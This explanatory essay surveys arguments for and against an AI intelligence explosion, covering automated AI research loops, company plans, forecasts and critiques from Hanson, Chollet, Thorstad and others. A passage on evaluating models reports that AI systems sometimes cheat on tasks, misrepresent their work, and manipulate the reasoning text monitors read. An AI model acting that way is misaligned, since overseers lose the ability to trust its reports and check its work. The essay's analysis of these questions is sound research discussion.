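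Other technologies have also helped to improve themselves. Better computer chips, for example, have long powered the tools that engineers use to design the next chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the work it does. As AI replaces people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research.

### One turn of the software loop

A company that wants its next model to reach a given ability with less computing power needs an idea, such as showing the model easy examples before hard ones. AI agents can now propose such ideas, and Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI predicts better than human experts which ideas will work. Conitzer adds that researchers can stumble on a good idea just by trying many things, which agents can do too. But people still choose the larger questions. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its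 own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up very little of the work OpenAI's researchers hand to agents.

Someone then has to turn the idea into code. AI has automated more of this step than of any other, and some researchers at the leading companies now delegate all their coding to it.

An agent might then run an experiment by training one small model with the new ordering and another without it, comparing them, and looking for errors if the results make no sense. Several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now do much of it. Agents still fail, however, at some debugging that experienced people can finish in hours or days. The experiment also takes computing time, however quickly the agent works, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

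If the result looks good, the company can include the change in a full training run. People decide whether to commit the computers, and the run can take three months or more. The company can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly training an existing model further, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much this can improve the model.

The company then has to evaluate the new model. AI can help run the tests, but AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so their reports need checking. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that AI progress will increasingly be limited by how much confidence people have in monitoring. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. This has become less reliable, because the newest models can manipulate that text and complete some complex tasks without writing any.

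Finally, if the people in charge approve, they put many copies of the new model to work on the research at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that when AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If AI did all the research, efficiency gains at even the present rate would increase the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

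The slowest steps limit the speed of the whole loop. If one turn takes twelve months, including three for the training run, then doing everything else ten times as fast shortens the turn to 3.9 months, which makes the loop about three times as fast. Acceleration is therefore likely to come in stages, as AI takes over one step and the next one then limits the pace.

### A loop that may not need general intelligence

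The software loop requires a much less capable system than Good's ultraintelligent machine. The system only has to be good enough at AI research to build a successor that is better at it. Conitzer suggests that an AI might be able to train a model more powerful than itself if it could introduce a few key algorithmic improvements.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its competitors, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's.

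Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by separating narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Better algorithms increase both, but only narrow capability feeds back:

better algorithms → more narrow capability → still better algorithms

Broad capability is a by-product of this loop and can lag far behind without slowing it. How far it lags depends on an elasticity, here the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent:

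growth of broad capability = elasticity × growth of algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency grows by 20 per cent a year and the elasticity is 0.5, broad capability grows by 10 per cent a year. If the growth of efficiency doubles to 40 per cent but the elasticity falls to 0.2, broad capability grows by only 8 per cent. AI research would be accelerating while progress in AI's general usefulness slowed.

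Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of data could cause such a fall. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it works. But Chan and colleagues note that in biology, useful feedback may depend on slower and more expensive real-world experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the line between narrow and broad capability is a simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably also affect mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check, and it might eventually spread to other work. AI research also requires judgement about which problems are worth pursuing, and if AI lacked this judgement, a shortage of people could slow the loop.

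Still, the distinction weakens the old reassurance that an explosion can't start until AI has general intelligence. It is reassuring in a different way, because the early stages might change AI laboratories much more than the rest of the world. Chan and colleagues say that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in a few fields long before it became superhuman in general. But one of the fields they mention is cybersecurity, where a narrow ability could do a lot of damage.

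### Growth spurts

AI might also be good at improving only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the computing power that process needs, the total falls to 75. Halving it again brings the total to 62.5, and a third halving brings it to 56.25. Overall efficiency rises by 33 per cent, then 20, then 11. Even if each halving arrives twice as quickly as the last, the total cannot fall below 50, so efficiency can at most double. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

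A spurt can also end because an algorithm is already close to its limit. If the program that runs a model's calculations on a chip is 50 per cent efficient, a perfect version would be only twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by factors of ten or more and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with new model architectures, where checking takes many.

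Early evidence is hard to interpret because a company in a growth spurt might think an intelligence explosion had begun. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests the feedback in 2026 is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

### Who expects research to be automated

The AI companies are openly trying to automate their own research. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Kahn reports that OpenAI met this goal by its own measures. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. The company admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

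Investors are funding similar work elsewhere. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI. Another start-up, Discovery Loop, has money and computing power from Google and plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures. These plans are better evidence of what companies want than of what will happen, since a company raising money has reason to sound confident.

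The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. It follows an invented company whose AI systems make its algorithmic research 50 per cent faster in early 2026, four times as fast by March 2027 and about fifty times as fast by September 2027. The speed-up grows with every generation of AI, but most of it comes within a few months. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. They moved their dates earlier again in 2026.

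Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The participants generally expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample is too small to show what the field as a whole thinks.

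Gradual progress may not give the public a warning. Seventeen of the 25 respondents expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. Chan and colleagues also warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing. Acceleration that was gradual to the company's staff might then seem sudden to everyone else.

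Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026 as a warning to policymakers. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, as well as Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They list four things that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limited computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. They ask governments to develop ways of slowing the process, prepare for its effects, and require companies to report how much of their research AI does.

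The warning is more cautious than some of the coverage suggested. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that the authors say self-improving models "will" create an explosion, but adds that they consider it far from certain. The paper itself says that automation could cause one. The warning also doesn't commit the companies to anything, because the authors signed in a personal capacity, as the Greek publication InfoCom notes in *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026).

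### The case for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay point by point in 2021. He accepts that a mediocre self-improver will come before a great one, but thinks the gap might be a month or an hour rather than five years. His example is Fermi's reactor, which was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it first did so. He adds that feedback with a multiplication ratio of 0.999 behaves very differently from feedback with a ratio of 1.001.

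Crossing the threshold does not by itself produce a jump. At a ratio of 1.001, growth takes about 693 rounds to double, or nearly 58 years if each round takes a month. A sudden takeoff requires the ratio to rise well above one within a few rounds, or the rounds to become very short. Long training runs slow the AI loop much as the late neutrons slowed Fermi's reactor, so the speed of progress depends heavily on whether AI can find large improvements that don't need a new run.

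Yudkowsky also objects that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary technology may have far less than 95 per cent of the effect. His examples include AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which broke the trend in computer Go with only a small amount of new technology. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the extreme case, in which finding one missing insight turns AI from a pattern-matcher into something truly intelligent. Nobody can rule out such an insight in advance. But AlphaGo's jump was in a single game and did not help it design a better program, so it is weak evidence about a whole research process.

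The economy might not give much warning of a far more powerful AI system either. Yudkowsky argues that laws and bureaucracy would stop even quite capable AI from transforming industries such as housebuilding, and he expected world output to grow at roughly its usual rate until such a system arrived.

The evidence so far partly supports both men. By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of AI research under human direction, the kind of intermediate stage Christiano predicted. But world output was growing far more slowly than the 19 per cent a year his test requires.

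Christiano himself now thinks the later stages could be fast. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. Yet in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that fully automated AI research could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. He considers the evidence very uncertain but thinks a rapid intelligence explosion might follow, in which six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this happened soon, world output would probably not have time to double over four years first, unless the economy responded slowly. The gradual stage would then have taken place mostly inside the AI companies.

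## The case that self-improvement will slow down rather than explode

Some sceptics about an intelligence explosion have argued that better machine minds would hardly change the pace of progress. Others, including most of those writing in 2026, accept that AI is speeding up its own development and deny only that the process will run away. If AI doubles the speed of research at a company, that is evidence against the first view but not the second.

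### Ability as many small skills

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Dai and Crowley) traces the dispute between Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky from blog posts in late 2008 to a live debate in 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014. Hanson mainly argues against what he calls a "local" explosion, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in AI software, and the team and its system then advance very quickly (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

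Hanson doubts that any single innovation could do so much. He thinks a capable mind consists of many well-made parts, and that improving one does little for the rest. In a reply to Bostrom on his own blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that people were poor at writing software to match the modules in human brains, and at writing software that makes more software. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings.

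Suppose a task draws equally on 1,000 modules, and an innovation makes ten of them twice as fast. The whole task then takes only 0.5 per cent less time. But if all 1,000 modules depend on one underlying method, an innovation that doubles its speed halves the time for the whole task. A commenter on Overcoming Bias saw this as the crux, and argued that Hanson's picture of separately built modules is wrong if intelligence has a simple core, such as a universal learning algorithm, and there is a general way to apply it in different fields.

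The history of machine learning mostly favours the simple core. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, points to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days without human games and surpassed all human players. Nobody had to build its knowledge of the game piece by piece. Language models have since learned law, chemistry and programming through much the same training process, so knowledge spread over a whole economy can end up in one system, and Hanson's estimate of "centuries" now looks far too long.

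Hanson's conclusion that no single system will pull far ahead of the others has held up better. In the Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes two or perhaps three laboratories with access to the best models. They draw on the same published research and buy chips from the same industry. One of them could still pull ahead if it automated its research well before the others. Even if Hanson is right that none will, many companies could accelerate together.

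### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a different objection in a 2011 article directed at Ray Kurzweil. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045.

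Allen and Greaves were pessimistic because of what they called the complexity brake. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them explaining that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer chip contains billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves add that the more closely researchers look at neurons, the more variation they find.

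Cannon (2011) answered in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model and simulate things they do not understand, for instance by scanning them. Events have since confirmed the general point, but not the scanning example. Developers built today's language models without a detailed theory of the brain, and they understand the trained models only in part. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it did not slow AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected.

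Lambert has revived the idea in a form that fits current AI. He argues that building a leading model is becoming more complex, so some of the benefit of better AI is lost at each step, which he calls "lossy" self-improvement. AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as how well a model predicts text, but a useful model has to do well on many measures at once. Agents are also hard to use in large numbers. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas.

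Losses alone would not stop an explosion. If a new model would double the speed of research, and friction wastes a fifth of the result, research still becomes 1.6 times as fast. Lambert's argument holds only if the losses grow as companies use more agents and computing power, and he thinks they do. But his example shows a limit on the people who direct agents, and he gives little evidence for his prediction that AI systems directing other agents will soon reach the same limit. Lambert still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, but he thinks that in retrospect progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

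### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* goes further than Lambert. Chollet argues that people's ability to solve problems depends on their bodies, upbringing, tools and culture as well as their brains. A gifted person ten thousand years ago grew up without writing and met few intellectual challenges, and so achieved little. People with exceptionally high IQs today do not have exceptional power over the world. Chollet expects civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI, but thinks a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build something more intelligent than itself. Jebari and Lundborg's *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

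Chollet also rejects the idea of general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only some of those problems, and they have patterns. Consider someone predicting the flips of a possibly biased coin. A rule devised by Laplace gives the probability of heads, after *M* heads and *N* tails, as

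(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at about two-thirds. A rule that always gives 73 per cent is excellent for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule is nearly as good for that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it works for coins with any other bias. A person can also see that heads and tails are alternating, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot detect. Methods can therefore be more or less general, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people are as general as possible.

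Yudkowsky replies to the argument from high IQs that all human brains share one basic design. The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no ape ever could. He also doubts that a civilisation thinks as well as its number of brains suggests. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a game of chess, though they coordinated online and were led by four chess masters.

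These are good replies to the claim that an AI could not far surpass individual people. Chollet's argument that minds need experience is stronger. Yudkowsky points out that a mind can need some experience without needing a lot, and AlphaGo Zero needed only three days. But AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in a perfect simulation of Go, and most of the world can't be simulated that well.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, has modelled how the need for real tests limits the benefit of intelligence. An agent tests one hypothesis at a time. With probability β it picks the best available, and otherwise it picks at random, with a chance *r* of picking a useful one. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

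β + (1 − β)*r*.

If *r* is 0.1, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the better agent is 4.8 times as fast. The better agent can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare useful hypotheses are, because both agents wait equally long for each result. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 units when each test took one unit.

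The ceiling follows from Luuk's assumptions, and an agent that ran many tests at once or found a quicker kind of test could exceed it. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The need for experience is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress in medicine or manufacturing than to expect self-improvement to stall inside an AI company.

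### Is science a self-improving system?

Chollet's other main argument is historical. Science improves itself, because discoveries give researchers better knowledge and tools to make more. Yet he thinks it has advanced at a roughly steady pace. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) estimated that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and rose about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. But he judged that physics advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

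Chollet explained this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each puts 100 points of effort into the most valuable discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that contributions shrink exponentially, so even exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress.

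His figures do not support that conclusion. If contributions kept shrinking by the same proportion as from 801 to 310, the third would be about 120, not 246. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which rise roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. On that pattern, four times as many researchers produce twice the progress. An exponentially growing number of researchers would then produce exponential progress, at half the growth rate, until the field began to run out of discoveries.

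Chollet also modelled an AI that does research on AI. Each discovery makes the AI faster but is worth less than the last by a constant factor. If the factor is two, the AI's total knowledge never reaches twice the value of the first discovery, so its speed levels off and its progress fades. This result follows from the assumption that values shrink by a constant factor. If instead the AI's knowledge grew with the square root of its effort, as in Chollet's own simulation, and its speed rose in proportion to its knowledge, it would advance at a steady pace until discoveries ran short. Chollet presented the model without data and invited readers to treat it as something from "a random blog", but later added a note citing a 2018 article by P. Collison and M. Nielsen as supporting evidence.

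Yudkowsky largely agrees that science has recently progressed at a steady pace, but he blames this on bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. Every new scientist, for example, must learn the field from scratch. He asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only computers to experiment with. Allowing for the time experiments take, he guesses progress might be 50 times as fast. Chollet had claimed that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, which implies almost no speed-up.

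That part of Chollet's case now looks wrong, because it is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate of how much AI assistance has sped up progress at Anthropic. His claim that discoveries get harder to make remains, since it does not depend on his views about minds and culture.

### Thorstad on the growth assumption

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, relies on that claim but not the rest. His 2024 paper grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to how much growth an explosion requires. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, it increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

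Thorstad calls the prediction of an intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Sustained growth of this kind would be unique in the history of technology, which is a fair reason to start out doubtful. But a technology that did its own research would also be unique, so how extraordinary the claim is depends on what one compares it with. The comparison with past growth matters less once there is direct evidence about how AI affects AI research.

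Thorstad's next argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. The obvious reply uses Yudkowsky's distinction between fixed and improving researchers. Ideas became harder to find for people whose brains stayed the same, whereas a self-improving AI would get better at finding them. Thorstad answers that the pond is depleted for every fisher, including one who is improving. Both points are true, and whether research speeds up or slows down depends on whether researchers improve faster than ideas become harder to find.

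The futurist Ramez Naam used a simple formula to argue that self-improvement would slow down, in a passage that Gwern quotes. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself (√2 ÷ 2). But his calculation leaves out that the team, at level 1, built a mind at level 2. If the same law applies to both, the AI at level 2 can build one at about 2.8, which can build one at 3.4, and so on towards a limit of 4. Returns still diminish, but the AIs level off at twice the intelligence of the first one.

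*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum post from about 2011, raises the same worry by comparing intelligence to a searchlight. More intelligence reaches further, but the next discovery may be even further away. The post also asked why no program had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a reader later replied that one now had.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, such as the long training runs in the software loop. In his example, even if the steps that take up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time became almost instantaneous, the algorithm would run at most ten times as fast. A tenfold speedup would still be a dramatic change if it applied to AI research. Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, and that the world economy has kept growing because people so often found them. Neither man shows how easily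 an AI could get around the particular bottlenecks it would face.

His last argument is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises so slowly with computing power, an explosion would require computing power to grow implausibly fast.

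But whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale. In the Elo system, used to rate chess and Go players, a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites defenders of the explosion to supply a measure that rises exponentially. METR has since supplied one by timing how long skilled people need for the tasks that AI can complete. It remains unclear whether that measure tracks the ability to design better AI, the only ability that matters for the feedback.

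### Thorstad's reply to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad's reply to Chalmers concentrates on the proportionality thesis and the example of Turing. He objects that the example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when few of the easy discoveries had been made. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. The machines Turing designed perhaps could not design anything themselves, so they are weak evidence about a chain in which each system designs the next.

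These objections succeed against the example, but they do not refute the thesis itself. Chalmers had other reasons for the thesis, though he considered none of them conclusive.

Thorstad also examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, to be low. He accepts that developers might quickly improve the first simulated brain, and that an AI system might gain from more reading or more computers, but argues that none of these gains has to be explosive. He notes that humanity already has everything in its libraries, and that this has helped us only to a limited extent. He thinks the suggestions that only one insight is missing, or that a system might suddenly become able to reason generally about its own improvement, restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

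His most technical objection concerns Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Let a system's intelligence be *I*, and let its optimisation power rise in proportion to *I*. With constant recalcitrance, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom gets singular growth by setting recalcitrance at 1/*I*:

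rate of improvement = *I* ÷ (1/*I*) = *I*².

He justifies this with Moore's law. If constant effort kept doubling the power of computers every 18 months, each unit of effort must have produced larger and larger gains. Thorstad replies that the effort grew, and that by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as much research as in 1971.

He is right about the history, but the correction weakens the argument less than he suggests. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. The effort behind each doubling rose only 18-fold, so the effort behind each added transistor fell enormously. Bostrom's formula is based on added units, not doublings. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, the formula would still give singular growth.

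Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his separate claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware. If every doubling of capacity adds the same amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence rose 18-fold, and the formula predicts that progress will slow down. So people cannot settle the matter from the historical record until they agree on what to measure. Thorstad has shown that Bostrom and Chalmers did not establish the case for an explosion, which is most of what he set out to do. He does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

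### Limits from physics, logic and testing

Yampolskiy considers arguments that any self-improving program must reach a limit. The simplest is that every computer needs matter and energy, and the speed of light limits how fast its parts can communicate, so no machine can become infinitely intelligent. Yampolskiy adds that we are obviously far from these limits. Yudkowsky calls the reassuring version of this argument "bounded, therefore harmless", and compares it to noting that a supernova is not infinitely hot. Physical limits rule out infinite growth, but a machine could far exceed human intelligence before reaching them.

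Some problems also leave no room for improvement. Computer scientists have solved the game of draughts, so a program can already play it perfectly. Other problems appear to need so much computing time that extra intelligence would not help much. A reader commenting on the 2011 forum post noted that designing circuits and managing a computer's memory involve such problems, but conceded that the mathematical results concern the hardest cases and that the cases engineers meet are often easier. Engineers have improved chips for decades using solutions that are good but not perfect.

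Yampolskiy also describes attempts to prove that self-improvement cannot go far. One starts by assuming that a program cannot solve a certain problem. If the program rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the argument goes, it was able to solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. This is wrong because a program may be able to do things after changing that it could not do before, just as a student can learn to solve a problem that was once too hard.

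Matt Mahoney's more careful result is that a program gains very little information by improving itself. The *n*th version can be described as the original program plus an instruction to let it improve itself *n* times, so describing the billionth version takes only about 30 more bits than describing the original. This is correct for a program that takes no outside input, but the length of a description is a poor measure of ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, but working out how to play well from them takes an enormous amount of computing.

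Testing whether a new version is better is a more practical difficulty. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a property such as high intelligence. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine could not fully certify a successor that reasons as it does. Developers can avoid both problems by testing the programs they build instead of seeking a general proof, but they still have to decide what counts as better. If one version is stronger at chess and another at poker, it is unclear which is the improvement. Nobody has a good test for general intelligence above the testers' own level. Developers can test a new chess program by playing it against the old one, even if nobody understands its moves, but they have no comparable test for research judgement.

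Yampolskiy also worries that errors could build up. A bug that does no immediate harm may pass from one version to the next and combine with others, until the system fails or misjudges its successors. Keeping old versions and testing new ones would help only with errors that the tests reveal. Of Yampolskiy's obstacles, the difficulty of testing and the build-up of errors seem the most serious for real AI research, because they can arise in a machine far from the limits of physics or logic. They could give a company reason to slow down and check its work, though a company racing its competitors might not.

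A self-improving system might also become too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain. The success of machine learning weakens this objection, as it does Allen and Greaves's, because developers can train a better system without fully understanding either the old one or the new one.

### Sceptics who accept that AI is speeding up

The sceptics of 2026 have had to explain a good deal of real acceleration. Salvaggio does so by asking what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every self-improvement loop needs some signal of whether a change is good. In programming and mathematics, a computer can check the answer and developers reward models for getting it right, which helps to explain why models have improved so much at both. In other fields, people still have to judge the results. The "self" that improves therefore includes the model, its tests and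 the people who correct it.

Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had to design and run experiments and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone placed beside its own loudspeaker, which produces only a howl. Der Spiegel (2026) similarly reports that people still choose which code the AI should improve and have to check the results, so a fully automatic loop might stop after one round.

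This account usefully describes what companies have yet to automate, but it does not show that they cannot automate it. Chan and colleagues reported that AI can already help to choose research ideas, and a loop that includes people can still speed up a great deal.

Naam now accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he estimates that the feedback would have to be several times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress far faster than nearly any other technology and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

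Even without a runaway, self-improvement could proceed at a wide range of speeds. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argued in a series of blog posts that machine intelligence will not become infinite and that exponential growth is the obvious alternative. Exponential growth need not be explosive, since a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest also grows exponentially. But growth can also be super-exponential without becoming infinite, a possibility that Ord considers neglected. He finds singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because the time needed for each round of self-improvement would have to shrink towards zero.

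Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, says he is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and unsure how much the question matters in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

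## The case that few researchers work on general intelligence and that progress is slow

Someone could accept every argument for an intelligence explosion and still not expect one soon if hardly anyone was building the general machine that most of those arguments assume. In the 2000s and 2010s, several well-known AI researchers described their field this way. Most of them wanted to build general intelligence themselves and complained that their colleagues had given up on it. They knew the field well, but some were seeking money for their own work on general intelligence, which gave them a reason to stress the neglect.

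They argued that AI researchers began with the aim of general intelligence, but in the 1970s and 1980s turned to problems they could solve and get funded, leaving the original aim to a small group. In their view, progress towards it was slow largely because so few people were working on it.

### How AI turned to narrow problems

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that launched the field. In NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2010 interview, he recalls that the goal was "to build something that could do everything we do". He and his colleagues thought this might take 30 or 40 years.

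Some early programs matched that ambition. The General Problem Solver split a goal into smaller and smaller goals until simple rules could deal with each one. The program solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but could not learn anything, according to Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the introduction to the book that gave AGI its name. By the 1970s, according to American Heritage magazine, nobody could get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. Researchers began to limit themselves to single problems, such as vision.

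Much of what they built was useful, and by the late 1970s people were using it in many fields. But Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, complained that each "expert system", a program that applies specialist knowledge, worked for only one application. Chess programs could not recognise text, for example, and nobody had a good idea of how to combine programs that did different tasks. Minsky partly blamed programmers' habit of looking for the single best method and then removing its bugs. He thought a system that combined several imperfect methods would have been more robust.

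Two large projects of the 1980s went against the trend, but neither did much to improve the reputation of general AI. Cyc, led by Doug Lenat, set out to write down all of common sense as statements in formal logic. This took so much effort that the project soon drifted away from general intelligence. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build intelligent computers, also failed to reach its original goals.

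Nils Nilsson, who helped build Shakey, an early mobile robot, compared AI research to mountaineering. In his *Routes to the Summit*, the first climbers get up the lower slopes easily, run into trouble, and go back to improve their equipment. The new equipment is so good that many of them leave the mountain for the "green valleys" below and use it on problems in biology, business and defence.

Many researchers approved of the move to narrow problems. Wang and Goertzel, in their *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, quote a standard textbook that praises the change for making AI more rigorous. Researchers now had to support their claims with theorems or experiments, and to show that a method worked outside toy examples. Wang and Goertzel accept that applied AI achieved a lot, but they think the field made less progress towards general-purpose systems as a result, because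 the solutions to narrow problems did not combine into such a system.

That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2012, but it looks weaker now because the neural networks behind today's language models improved through years of competition on benchmarks for narrow tasks. For example, Google researchers first tested the Transformer mainly on translation.

### Why they stayed there

Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that work on AGI had acquired "a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. They thought the comparison was unfair, because known physics rules out perpetual motion but not general intelligence. They blamed the failure of the Fifth Generation project on the lack of any theory of how a mind works, and thought many researchers had wrongly concluded from it that trying to build a complete mind was a mistake.

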